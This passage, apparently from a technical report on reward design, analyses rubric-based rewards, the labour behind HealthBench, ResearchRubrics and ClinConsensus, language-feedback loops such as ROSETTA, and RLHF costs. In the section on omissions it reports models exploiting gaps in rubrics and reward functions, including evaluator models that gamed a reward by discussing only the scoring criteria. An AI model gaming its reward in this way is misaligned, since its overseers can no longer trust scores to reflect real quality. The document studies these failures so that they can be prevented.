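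One rubric that Gunjal and colleagues publish, written by a language model, has a more serious problem with its weights. It grades answers to a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with severely acidic blood. According to the reference answer, the usual formula yields 780 units, but the doctor should start with about 150 because rapid correction can do harm. The rubric gives 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for recommending 150 units, 4 for explaining why the first dose is only partial, 3 for showing the steps up to the reduced dose, 3 for using the patient's data and 2 for interpreting the blood test. It deducts 1 for not mentioning the risks of rapid correction.

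An answer that applies the formula to the patient's data and recommends all 780 units at once gets 5 + 3 − 1 = 7 of the 22 points. An answer that only advises asking a specialist gets −1. The rubric therefore scores five times the recommended dose above no dose, much as the published driving rewards scored a crash above a parked car. Gunjal and colleagues did not train on these numbers, because they replaced the points with labels such as "Essential" and "Optional". But an expert could find such a fault in a few minutes by scoring one dangerous answer and one harmless but useless answer before using a rubric.

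### The hours behind published rubrics

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that HealthBench involved 262 physicians and contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. That is an average of about 185 criteria per physician and 10 per conversation. Reports on two other sets of rubrics also include the hours worked.

In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote criteria for AI systems that search the web and produce long reports. Their 101 questions range from business planning to historical analysis. For each question, one person drafted the question and the criteria, a second reviewed them until both were satisfied, and a third made final adjustments. The writers had a strong background in science or engineering and worked on topics they knew, but were not specialists in each subject. The project took over 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per question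 and 65 minutes per criterion. This total may include the time nine people spent marking 303 reports to test the judges, in which case the writing took less time.

ClinConsensus, a Chinese medical benchmark, pairs each of its 2,500 cases with exactly 30 criteria. Zheng and colleagues chose this number after a pilot in which most cases needed between 28 and 32. Writing an easy case took around 8 physician-hours, a medium one 12 and a hard one 16, and independent review added 2 to 4. Each case therefore took 14 to 16 hours on average, including writing the case itself.

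| | People | Questions | Criteria | Hours per question | Minutes per criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 262 physicians | 5,000 | 48,562 | not known | not known |
| ResearchRubrics | 3 for each question | 101 | 2,593 | 28 | 65 |
| ClinConsensus | 141 physicians | 2,500 | 75,000 | 14–16 | 28–32 |

The ClinConsensus hours look doubtful. They total 35,000 to 40,000, so the stated budget of roughly 1.6 million yuan would pay only 40 to 46 yuan an hour, which seems low for hospital doctors. Zheng and colleagues give the budget as an order-of-magnitude estimate, so either figure could be far off. The minutes per criterion also don't separate new criteria from reused ones. Many criteria recur from case to case, and only 42% are unique to one case.

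Even so, these are large amounts of work for a single question. The 28 hours for one ResearchRubrics question would be about enough to watch all the clips in the 1,400 comparisons of a REvolve driving search. As with a checklist, this much set-up is worthwhile only if there are many answers to score.

### Ways to save the effort

Rubric writers can reuse criteria across questions. *Health-SCORE* (2026) condenses part of HealthBench into 29 general criteria. A program grouped criteria with similar meanings, and experts then revised the groups, removed outliers and settled the final wording. Two experts checked 500 of the program's assignments, a tenth of the total, and found 95% of them correct. But when Gunjal and colleagues used a short list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", for every question, it worked less well than separate rubrics because it missed each question's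 specific requirements.

Criteria can also come from documents that experts have already written for other purposes. The GAPS pipeline generates them from clinical guidelines. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ResearchQA, a benchmark whose criteria come largely from published survey papers. It has 21,400 questions with about 7.5 criteria each, or about 160,000 criteria in total, more than three times as many as HealthBench. This approach works in fields with good surveys or guidelines, but not for questions that nobody has written about.

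For some requests, the checklist can be taken directly from the instruction. "Write a polite letter in French, under 200 words, that mentions the invoice number" gives four criteria without an expert's help. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) argue for training on checklists in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*. A checklist taken from the instruction covers what the user asked for but omits what a knowledgeable person would expect without being told. In the ResearchRubrics tests, the AI systems failed most often on these implicit requirements and on combining information from several sources.

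The most general method is to let a language model write the rubric and have people correct it. Sharma and colleagues refused to do this because they feared anchoring, where reviewers who start from a draft tend to accept its choice of criteria. They did not test this fear, but they did have a language model try to improve finished criteria by adding qualifications and examples. Agreement between the judge and human evaluators fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect and coin tosses score about 0.5. The additions had apparently changed what the criteria meant. Agreement was 0.01 to 0.03 higher when people's original criteria included short examples than when they did not.

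### Human-written against generated rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues compared the two kinds directly. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 HealthBench questions with different rewards, then used the physicians' rubrics to score each resulting model on 1,000 other questions. For the three rewards that used rubrics, the judge read the whole rubric and gave each answer one mark out of ten.

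| Reward during training | Score on new questions |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall mark, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Generated rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The generated rubrics did as well as the physicians' own, provided the language model writing them had seen a reference answer. This is surprisingly good, since the test used physicians' rubrics and should have favoured a model trained on them. The generated rubrics' lead of 1.1 points is too small to show that they are better. Another table in the same paper gives a score of 37.2% instead of 35.9% for what appears to be the same set-up, with generated rubrics and reference answers, so repeating the training could easily reverse the order.

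If an expert has to write the reference answers, the method saves the work of listing criteria and assigning points, but the expert still has to solve the problem. Without reference answers, the choice of language model made some difference. Rubrics from GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, and those from a model with 7 billion parameters led to 31.9%. All these models are old by now, and a current model may need a reference answer less often, at least for questions it can answer reliably.

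These figures concern training, where a rubric only has to steer the model in a useful direction. Errors in individual rubrics may cancel out over thousands of questions. They can't cancel out when someone uses a rubric to decide whether a single answer is safe, and the experiment does not support leaving out the expert in that case.

The quality of the criteria may also depend on the field. Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation*, consider most automatically generated criteria too superficial for judging scientific writing. They give no measurements to support this assessment of earlier work, but it is plausible because the value of a review or a related-work section depends on knowledge of the papers it discusses.

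### Do the points matter?

When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from generated rubrics, the trained model's score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%. Given the variation between runs, this is best read as no clear difference. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. The choice of criteria seems to have mattered more than their importance labels, which fits Dawes's finding that equal weights often predict well.

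Gunjal and colleagues also compared a judge that gave one overall mark with a program that added up the weights of the criteria ticked, with 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. The overall mark gave the strongest results. They call fixed weights potentially brittle but easier to interpret, since anyone can trace the total back to individual criteria.

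Zheng and colleagues left out weights altogether. They acknowledge that equal points ignore how dangerous a mistake is, and plan weights and penalties for unsafe advice as future work. Their main score instead gives no credit for the first nine criteria an answer meets. With $s$ criteria met out of 30, the answer receives

$$\frac{\max(0,\;s-9)}{21}.$$

An answer that meets 15 of 30 criteria gets 6/21, or 29%, instead of the 50% a simple proportion would give. The formula is meant to stop answers from earning credit for scattered details, but it still treats all criteria alike, so an answer that meets 29 criteria and misses the one about calling an ambulance scores 95%.

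Equal points are a sensible default when all the criteria describe desirable content, but not when a rubric covers both style and dangerous advice. ResearchRubrics gives each criterion from −5 to 5 points, based on written descriptions. A criterion gets 4 or 5 only if an answer that fails it would be fundamentally flawed, and 1 if it is a nice extra. The descriptions give the writers a common scale, but four nice extras still add up to as much as a critical requirement worth 4 points. For dangerous advice, a safer rule is to set the whole score to zero, so that good content cannot make up for it.

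### Faults in the criteria

A small trial reveals vague criteria such as "gives a helpful explanation", just as it reveals vague items on a checklist. If nearly every answer meets a criterion, it may have no effect on training. Gunjal and colleagues rewarded each answer relative to the other 15 answers to the same question, so when ticks are added up, a criterion that all 16 answers meet doesn't affect the rewards.

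Overlapping criteria distort the weights, just as splitting an attribute does. In the bicarbonate rubric, one criterion gives 5 points for using the right formula and another gives 3 for showing the calculation, so arithmetic can earn 8 points while the safe dose earns 5. Evaluators can find overlap by looking for criteria that are almost always met or missed together.

Negative criteria are easy to get backwards. The bicarbonate rubric deducts a point if the answer "does not mention" the risks, which works as intended. A chemistry rubric in the same paper also assigns −1, but to the criterion that the answer "must not" make a certain mistake, so read literally it penalises answers that avoid the mistake. For the version that adds up ticks, Gunjal and colleagues gave pitfalls a positive weight of 0.9, assuming they all describe good behaviour. That corrects the chemistry rubric but makes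 the bicarbonate rubric reward answers that don't mention the risks. Removing the pitfalls from training left the score at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that language models are bad at predicting common mistakes, and the inconsistent wording may have contributed. Writers can avoid the problem by always describing the fault, as in "recommends leftover antibiotics", and giving it negative points.

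Omissions are harder to detect because they don't show up in the scores. The sore-throat rubric has no criterion about painkillers, so a model could recommend twice the safe dose and still score 1. Models tend to learn to exploit such gaps during training, as they do gaps in a reward function. Şahinuç and colleagues observed something similar while training models to evaluate scientific texts. In early experiments, the models tried to exploit the reward by discussing only the scoring criteria. The researchers penalized responses that were too short or too long, to counter both this and a tendency to write without stopping.

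Long lists also favour long answers. In ResearchRubrics, the length of a report correlated with its score at 0.24 to 0.28 for two of the three systems tested. Sharma and colleagues think this partly reflects real content, since a longer report covers more ground. But a test in ClinConsensus suggests that a list can include more than experts themselves consider necessary. Physicians wrote answers to 285 of the cases, and other physicians marked them. The answers met a mean of 10.2 of the 30 criteria and a median of 9, so at least half of them would score zero on the benchmark's main measure. The 11 language models met between 40% and 52% of the criteria, compared with the physicians' 34%, although a different judge marked them. The physicians may have left out important points, or they may have written what a busy colleague would want to read. It would help to find out which before training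 on a rubric, because a model that learns to meet all 30 criteria may produce answers that are too long for readers to finish.

### When experts disagree about a tick

Splitting a judgement into small criteria does not remove disagreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged each pair of answer and criterion, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all pairs.

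Since the physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, chance would produce 65% agreement. Their actual agreement of 77.5% is about 36% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Replacing strict or lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement, because differences between individuals accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the decisions. The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Missing information was the most useful clue to disagreement. Physicians disagreed in 28% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, and in 13% when it was clear. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. A writer can therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by adding missing context and clarifying the question before writing criteria for it, though missing information explained only about 3% of the variation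 in disagreement.

GPT-4.1, the language model that marks answers in HealthBench, agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. This makes it a reasonable substitute for a single physician, but training repeats the judge's mistakes thousands of times in the same direction, whereas a group of physicians makes more varied mistakes. Checking a judge thoroughly also takes many decisions. Zheng and colleagues used 82,500 decisions on 250 cases to test their own judge on answers from 11 models not used in its training.

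In ResearchRubrics, judges agreed less with people when partial credit was allowed. Agreement scores were 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts, but 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Some of this drop is automatic, because guessing among three equally common verdicts would score only about 0.33, compared with 0.5 for two. The judges still did worse with three verdicts after adjusting for this, so a writer who wants partial credit would do better to split the criterion in two.

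### When the ticks miss the preference

An answer can score higher on a rubric and still be the one people like less. In *CriterAlign*, Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) studied this using a benchmark of people's choices between two pieces of code for the same task, often made after seeing the resulting web page or program. A language model that simply picked the better piece overall agreed with people 60.4% of the time. Existing methods that generated criteria, scored each piece separately and compared the totals did worse.

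Suppose two programs both draw a working chart, but the labels overlap in one of them. Both get the tick for "draws a working chart", so the criterion misses the difference that decides which one people choose. Scoring by a fixed sum of ticks is also a problem when one serious bug should outweigh several small advantages in style.

Li and colleagues reply that the criteria are worth keeping and that the problem is scoring the answers separately. In their method, the judge compares the two answers directly on each criterion and may declare a tie. The method splits tied criteria into finer ones, repeats every comparison with the answers in the opposite order, and discards verdicts that change. A final judge then weighs the remaining verdicts without a fixed formula. Agreement with people rose to 66.3%.

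Only part of this gain comes from comparing the answers directly. Li and colleagues also gave the judge written guidance, drawn from cases in a fifth of the data where its choices had differed from people's. The improved method's choices still differed from people's in a third of cases. All the criteria came from a language model, so the result provides little evidence about criteria written by experts.

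Experiments by Gunjal and colleagues support the idea that criteria can improve an overall judgement. Their judges gave each answer a mark out of ten, and judges of every size picked the preferred medical answer more often when they had the rubric. But the task was easier than choosing between two independent programs, because the rejected answers were deliberately altered versions of good ones.

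A training method may need a score for each answer on its own, which a direct comparison of two answers does not provide. Teams that have to add up rubric points can still ask an expert to choose between some pairs of answers without seeing the rubric. When the expert prefers the answer with the lower total, a one-sentence explanation will often identify a criterion the rubric lacks.

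## Free-text feedback and how it becomes a reward

A checklist or rubric covers only the faults its writer expected. In a comment box, an evaluator can report whatever they notice, but somebody then has to work out what the comment means for the reward. In recent work on robots, a language model does this as part of a loop:

1. An evaluator watches a rollout of the current policy.
2. They write what they liked or what should change.
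3. A language model interprets the comment with the help of the task description, the reward code and sometimes a record of what the robot did.
4. The model rewrites the reward function.
5. The computer trains a policy on the new function.
6. The evaluator watches the result and either comments again or stops.

### Four comments for a running robot

Ma and colleagues tried an early version of this loop in 2023 with a simulated humanoid. Written comments replaced the training statistics that Eureka normally gives GPT-4, and GPT-4 wrote one reward function per round instead of 16. The researchers made four comments:

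| What prompted the comment | What the comment asked for | What GPT-4 changed |
|---|---|---|
| The robot moved in forward squat jumps | Running | Added terms for alternating legs, feet on the ground and an upright torso |
| It waddled like a duck, with its torso very low | Upright running | Doubled the weight on uprightness, rewarded height and penalised a low torso |
| It hopped on one foot | Upright running | Penalised uneven use of the legs and fast rotation, but dropped the terms for height and a low torso |
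| The penalty for a low torso had disappeared from the code | Putting it back | Restored the penalty |

Twenty students who had not worked on the project compared the final humanoid with the one from Eureka's best automatic reward, which was judged only by speed. As mentioned earlier, a large majority preferred the final humanoid, which was slower and steadier.

The first three comments describe what anyone could see in a video, but the fourth required reading the reward code and noticing a missing term. An evaluator who saw only videos would have had to wait for the low torso to return and then complain again. Ma and colleagues kept the comments colloquial so that they would not require expertise, but they knew how the system worked, and an outsider might have needed more rounds of feedback.

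The printed code also matches the feedback less closely than its labels suggest. The term for alternating legs measures how far apart two joint positions are at a single moment, so holding a fixed pose earns just as much reward. The term for keeping the feet on the ground adds up a count over all the robots simulated in parallel and subtracts the total from each robot's reward, so an individual robot gains almost nothing by keeping its own feet down.

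Another early system, *Text2Reward* by Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), turns a stated goal into reward code and can revise the code after human feedback. In both systems the goal stays the same, and the comments are meant to help the robot reach it.

### Comments that change the task

People sometimes change their goals. After watching a robot stack three cubes, they may want a different order, or a row instead of a stack. *ROSETTA* (Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) describes a system that tries to satisfy each such comment by rewriting the reward once, in a three-stage process.

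The first stage, grounding, works out what the comment refers to. GPT-4o, a model that can read images, receives pictures from the rollout, the positions of the objects and a one-sentence description of the task. It summarises what the robot did, restates the comment in full and writes a new one-sentence goal. Here are three examples, in paraphrase:

| Comment | Situation | Restated comment |
|---|---|---|
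| No, get it to the centre | The robot had failed to push a ball to the centre of a target; the evaluator had earlier asked for a start from further back | Push the ball to the centre of the target, still starting further back |
| Can it pick up the other items too? | The apple was in the drawer and a soup can was not | Put the red soup can in the drawer |
| Light-coloured items in one bin, dark ones in the other | The robot had put four objects in the same bin | Apple and orange in one bin, baseball and tennis ball in the other |

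In the first example, the speaker says "no" to reject the robot's performance but still wants the same goal. A system that took the word as a rejection of the goal would have mistakenly changed the goal.

The second stage, staging, divides the task into single outcomes that the reward can pay for one after another. GPT-4o writes this plan in ordinary language. In the third stage, a model called o1-mini turns the plan into code, guided by a checklist of good practice. For a robot that has to put a bottle in a box, a reward that follows the checklist could look like this:

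$$r = r_{\text{grasp}} + [\text{bottle grasped}]\,(1-\tanh d) + 0.5\,[\text{bottle in box}]$$

Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is the distance from the bottle to its target in metres. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as $d$ grows, so once the robot holds the bottle, the middle term increases as the bottle gets closer to the target, from 0.54 at half a metre to 0.90 at ten centimetres. If the condition in the middle term were "bottle in box" instead of "bottle grasped", the robot would get no reward for carrying the bottle most of the way, and might never discover that carrying it leads to reward. The checklist includes a warning against this mistake.

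The instructions' printed example for this situation mistakenly sets the reward to $\tanh d$ instead of $1-\tanh d$, which would reward the robot for keeping the bottle away from the box. Another example in the same instructions uses the correct formula.

After o1-mini writes the code, a program runs it in the simulator and sends any error messages back for correction. The model then answers review questions. For example, it checks whether the reward ever falls as the task progresses, and whether the code allows for the width of objects, since the simulator reports the position of an object's centre. The reviews produce several versions of the function. The computer trains policies on up to three of them, and the evaluator chooses the one they like best.

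The system still has to choose numbers that the comment doesn't contain. When one evaluator commented that the robot was much too fast, the new code subtracted 0.5 from the reward at every step where the speed exceeded 0.02. The review questions call for a fixed limit like this because the robot can learn to stand still if the penalty grows with speed.

### One evaluator and a rolling ball

One published sequence begins with a robot arm pushing a ball to a target. After each new video, the evaluator scored their satisfaction from 0 to 100, where 50 means they were as satisfied as before.

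The evaluator first praised the way the robot used its claw and asked it to push the ball as far to the right as it could. The robot did so and scored 87.5. The evaluator then asked for its best spinning motion. The robot spun the ball sideways while pushing it to the right and scored 75.

Next, the evaluator said that the ball had rolled in a big circle and wondered whether the robot could use its gripper to just rotate the ball. The grounding stage restated this as a request to rotate the ball directly towards the goal. But "just" probably meant that the evaluator no longer cared where the ball went. The robot pushed the ball to the right again while rotating it, and the score fell to 50.

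In the fourth comment, the evaluator told the robot to stop pushing the ball to the goal and spin it in place, perhaps by twisting the gripper on top of it. The robot slowly rotated the ball that way and earned 100.

The third round wasted a training run on a misreading that was visible in the restated comment. The evaluator could have corrected it in a few seconds if they had seen the restatement before training began.

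### What the 87% and 86% measure

The abstract of *ROSETTA* reports an average success rate of 87% and human satisfaction of 86% across 116 comments. Five people hired through a freelance website wrote the comments in 35 sequences of two to four.

The 86% is the share of comments after which the evaluator was more satisfied with the new video than with the previous one. Evaluators answered for their favourite of up to three policies, so a single policy would have satisfied them less often. If three policies had independent chances of pleasing the evaluator, each would need only a 48% chance for at least one to succeed 86% of the time. The versions were edits of one another, so their chances were not independent, and the figure for a single version probably lies between 48% and 86%.

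The 87% success rate is based on a test that ROSETTA writes for each comment, so a policy can pass without doing what the evaluator wanted. The rate also counts only the most successful policy for each comment, which the evaluator often did not choose. Srivastava and colleagues found that only 66% of the chosen policies had the highest success rate among the options, and 27% succeeded less than half the time.

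Roboticists rated how well each of the three stages preserved the meaning of the comment. The published overall match is 78% for short tasks and 79% for long ones, but it leaves out comments that the roboticists found hard to interpret. Multiplying the average ratings of the three stages gives 71% and 60%. Multiplying the ratings for each comment and then averaging could give somewhat different figures, but the gap suggests that difficult comments lowered the match considerably, especially in long tasks.

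Later comments in a sequence still usually made evaluators more satisfied. In the short tasks, satisfaction rose after 90% of first comments, 80% of second and third comments and 89.5% of fourth comments. The success rate fell to 78% in the fourth round, partly because some evaluators insisted on difficult requests.

The comparison with older systems was less even. Srivastava and colleagues gave Eureka and Text2Reward one round per comment, although both were designed for several. According to the project page for *ROSETTA*, 80% of the comments changed the task's requirements, which the older systems could not handle properly. When a comment only asked for the same task to be done better, the older systems matched or outperformed ROSETTA. A team that has settled its goal therefore has little reason to adopt ROSETTA, which is more elaborate.

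### What happens without each stage

Srivastava and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. Without grounding, the satisfaction score for comments that depended on context fell from 80 to 68. Without staging, satisfaction scores were 22% lower overall. Without the review questions, the system did as well as the full system only on comments that asked for corrections, where the questions' extra advice apparently distracted the model.

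The version without grounding still had a high success rate. When a comment was too unclear, the later stages often returned almost the same reward function as before. The robot had already learned the task which that function rewarded, so it succeeded at something the evaluator had not asked for. Success rates alone would therefore have made grounding look unnecessary.

### How the loop fails

An error can carry over from one round to the next because the model sees the old reward code. In one case, the code set the gripper's target ten centimetres above an apple. The robot still learned the task, partly by luck. The model then copied the offset into the next reward function, and this time the robot kept trying to grasp the apple without going low enough. Both its success rate and the evaluator's satisfaction score were zero. Showing the model the old code helps it connect words with objects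 in the scene, but a reviewer should compare the old and new code for lines that nobody meant to keep.

Evaluators can also leave their priorities out of a comment. One evaluator wanted the robot to push a ball to a spot beside a bin instead of picking it up. The most successful policies picked it up and placed it there, because the bonus for reaching the exact spot outweighed the penalty for opening the gripper. The evaluator preferred a policy that pushed the ball feebly and never got it to the spot. Pushing mattered more to the evaluator than reaching the spot, but they had not said so in the comment. A reward engineer has to make this trade-off when setting weights, but here the language model made it without further input from the evaluator.

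Some requests are impossible to satisfy however clearly the evaluator words them. Srivastava and colleagues asked evaluators not to refer to earlier moments in the rollout, as a request to pause two centimetres above the ball and then continue would do. The reward code used only the current situation, so it couldn't check whether the pause had already happened, and the best policies for that request paused and never moved on. Evaluators also had to avoid asking for several things at once, and in the short tasks they were not supposed to ask the robot to let go of an object. They could choose their own words but, as with a checklist, could request only what the code could measure and the robot could learn.

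### How long a comment takes

ROSETTA's evaluators needed one to three minutes to fill in each form, after watching a clip of two to six seconds. Each comment required two forms, one for describing the video and writing the comment and another for judging the result. For 116 comments, the forms took about 4 to 12 hours in total. Waiting for responses took much longer, since evaluators had up to 24 hours to respond each time, and a sequence of four comments lasted two to four days.

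For written text, the figure usually quoted comes from *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer et al., 2023), which collected feedback on summaries of online posts and reportedly found that writing feedback took about three times as long as making a comparison. This ratio depends heavily on whether reading time is counted. Suppose an evaluator spends 80 seconds reading in either case, then 10 seconds choosing or 190 seconds writing. The comment takes three times as long if reading counts and 19 times as long if it doesn't. The ratio is also a poor guide to feedback on robots, because watching two 40-second clips takes much longer than reading two short summaries, which narrows the relative gap between choosing and commenting.

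Scheurer and colleagues used the comments without a reward function. A language model wrote several revisions of a summary based on the comment, a second step selected the revision that followed the comment best, and the model then trained on the selected revisions. Learning from both comments and comparisons worked better than learning from either alone, so the comments, which took extra time to write, contributed something that comparisons did not.

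Comments can also be reused as training data. In *HelpSteer3* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues used human feedback and edits to train one model that criticises draft answers and another that revises them. The time people spend writing comments then helps with many more answers than they read, provided the first model's criticism covers what they would have noticed.

Evaluators could give feedback faster by speaking than by typing. In *Speech Is 3x Faster than Typing for English and Mandarin Text Entry on Mobile Devices*, Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues (2016) found speech about three times faster, but their participants entered prewritten sentences, whereas an evaluator also has to decide what to say. The time saved would therefore be smaller for comments, and smaller still compared with typing on a full keyboard. Evaluators can also talk while watching a video, and the recording shows which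 moment each remark refers to.

### A reason beside a comparison

An evaluator who has just chosen between two rollouts can add a few words explaining why, instead of writing a whole comment. This can keep the reward model from attributing the choice to the wrong feature, which is a common error.

Suppose that in every training pair, one car steers more steadily than the other and is also slower. The steadier car is ahead by 1 unit of steadiness and 2 units of slowness, and evaluators prefer it 73% of the time because of its steering. The comparisons don't reveal which feature matters. A simple model that starts with both weights at zero and learns by small steps raises them in proportion to the differences, so slowness gets twice the weight of steadiness. If the evaluators give steadiness as their reason, the model can put all the weight there:

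| | Weight on steadiness | Weight on slowness | Steady, slow car preferred to jerky, fast car | Steady, fast car preferred to jerky, slow car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons alone | 0.2 | 0.4 | 73% | 35% |
| Comparisons with reasons | 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |

The two models fit the training data equally well, but only the model without reasons predicts that people will prefer a jerky car when the steady car is also fast.

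*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang et al., 2026) introduces ReCouPLe, which ties a learned reward to the reasons people give for their preferences. Hwang and colleagues report that its reward accuracy was up to 1.5 times that of other methods when conditions differed from those in training, and that policies for new tasks performed up to twice as well. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the method it beat by a factor of 1.5 was right at most 67% of the time. Both figures are the largest gains reported, so a team can expect smaller gains on average.

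The method depends on people giving their real reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked to explain their choice. Evaluators of driving videos may likewise say "smoother" when they preferred a clip because it came second. A designer can test this by including some pairs in which one car drives more smoothly but the other is better in every other respect. If evaluators who give smoothness as their reason keep choosing the jerkier car, the designer should not use their reasons in training.

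### Specific comments

A comment is more useful the more it narrows down what to change. In *PCGRLLM* (2025), Baek, Kim and colleagues used language models to write rewards for a system that generates game levels to match a story. Specific comments on the levels improved the results more than generic ones. The goal was to reduce human labour, so the study is better evidence about what feedback a language model can use than about what people tend to write.

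Eureka's humanoid fits the pattern, since GPT-4 dropped the low-torso penalty after the comment about hopping, which asked only for upright running in general.

Evaluators can give specific feedback without technical knowledge. ROSETTA instructs them to describe outcomes and not to guess how the robot works. For a sweeping robot, its example of a good comment is that crumbs remain near the couch, and its example of a poor one is that the robot should calculate more precise trajectories. A designer can write two or three such examples in a few minutes, and they probably improve comments more than a general request for detail.

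### When text is worth the effort

Free-text feedback is most useful early in a project, when nobody yet knows which faults a checklist should include. It also records how bad a fault is, which a ticked box does not.

Free-text feedback can also suggest a cause. One ROSETTA evaluator asked twice for a ball to be placed in a bin, and both times the robot lifted the ball above the bin and held on to it. The evaluator then guessed that hovering first was the problem and asked the robot to put the ball straight down into the corner, which worked. Guessing at the mechanism went against the advice, but the feedback still described visible behaviour, and the evaluator could not have conveyed it by ticking "ball placement".

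The easiest way to reduce the effort of writing feedback is to ask for less of it. Evaluators can choose between two clips every time but comment only when something surprises them or when both clips are bad. After a few rounds, the designer can turn the most frequent complaints into a checklist, which takes less effort to fill in and shows how often each fault occurs, and keep a comment box for discovering other faults.

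When a comment is ambiguous, the system should quickly check with the evaluator before training, by showing its restatement of the comment and anything it can't do. ROSETTA already instructs the model to name any part of a request that it can't carry out, so passing this on would take no extra work. If a comment involves a trade-off, the system can often settle it by asking one more question, such as whether the robot should still push the ball if that means missing the spot.

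Uneven detail becomes a problem when several people comment on the same policy. Suppose nine evaluators each write one sentence about jerky steering and a tenth writes six about speed. Speed takes up 40% of the sentences that the language model reads, although only a tenth of the evaluators raised it. A program or a person should first split the comments into single points and count how many people made each one. An evaluator who always writes "looks fine" may need to be asked something more specific, such as what the worst moment in the clip was.

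Dependence on the interpreting model is harder to remove, because a comment may produce different code when the model or the wording changes. A team can measure this by taking about ten old comments and rewording each in two ways that keep its meaning. The model writes a reward function for every version, and a program uses each function to score a few invented situations, such as a steady car and a twitching one at the same speed. If rewording a comment changes how the situations rank, the reward function depends on the phrasing. The team can repeat the test whenever it replaces the model.

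## What the preference data costs beside an RLHF pipeline

Reward code that evaluators steer with ticks or comments is an alternative to RLHF's learned reward models. Hazra and colleagues claim that RLHF needs far more data than REvolve. They count 1,400 comparisons for REvolve (10 evaluators × 20 pairs × 7 generations) but give no count for RLHF. They argue that a reward model for driving needs a large neural network to turn a video into a score, and they cite a video classifier that trains on 650,000 clips from the Kinetics collection.

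Those clips are labelled by what they show, not by which of two is better. The number of examples a network needs to recognise many kinds of action is a poor basis for estimating how many comparisons it needs to tell good driving from bad. A reward model also doesn't have to learn vision from scratch. In a simulator, engineers can give it the speed, position and steering commands that GPT-4's reward code uses.

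Hazra and colleagues' other comparison is with a Lyft dataset of more than 1,000 hours, which 20 cars recorded over four months. They use it for comparison with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. The dataset is for predicting how traffic moves, so it isn't preference data either. None of the methods they tested against REvolve used a learned reward model.

### How many comparisons one task needs

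*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which brought RLHF to deep reinforcement learning, offers a fairer comparison. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each simulated robot and Atari game. Evaluators compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds per pair on average. The human times below are calculated from that pace.

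| Task | Comparisons | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard robot tasks, each | 700 | 35 to 60 minutes |
| Atari games, each | 5,500 | 5 to 8 hours |
| A one-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | under an hour |
| A two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | under an hour |
| Keeping level with other cars in a racing game | about 1,300 | 1 to 2 hours |

In the robot tasks, policies trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched policies trained on the benchmark's own reward. Results in the Atari games were mixed. Training on human feedback beat training on the game's own score in the racing game Enduro, because evaluators rewarded any progress towards overtaking, but it never got the learner past the first level of Q\*bert. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, so the exact ranking of the games means little.

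A reward model for one task can therefore need half as many comparisons as REvolve or four times as many. The ratio implied by the 650,000 clips was more than 400.

The number of comparisons is also a poor measure of effort, because clips differ in length. REvolve's 1,400 pairs contain about 27 hours of video, while 700 pairs of 1.5-second clips contain 35 minutes. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. Very short clips saved little time, since evaluators needed a moment to work out what was happening. The researchers therefore chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length.

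For driving, that length is probably more than two seconds, since a hesitant turn takes longer than that to see. If evaluators watched two ten-second clips side by side and then took five seconds to choose, they would get through 5,500 comparisons in 23 hours, less time than it takes to watch REvolve's clips one after the other.

RLHF also needs evaluators to be available while the policy trains, just as REvolve needs them after every generation. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the task. In Pong, one policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept up the same rally endlessly.

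### The bill for the driving search

REvolve requires little human effort relative to its computing. Each generation of the driving search used 16 graphics processors (GPUs) for about 50 hours, so seven generations took about 5,600 GPU-hours over at least two weeks. The searches for the simulated humanoid and the robotic hand took 24 hours per generation, or 2,688 GPU-hours each.

Christiano and colleagues priced both labour and computing for one Atari run. They paid about $700 a month for a machine with one GPU, or 96 cents an hour. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) give a more recent figure for wages in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*. They used California's minimum wage, which works out to $15.64 an hour from their totals.

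| Item in the driving search | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Watching 1,400 pairs side by side | 14 | $213 |
| Watching them one after the other | 27 | $426 |
| The same, with 20 seconds per pair to choose and tick | 35 | $547 |
| GPU time | 5,600 | $5,370 |

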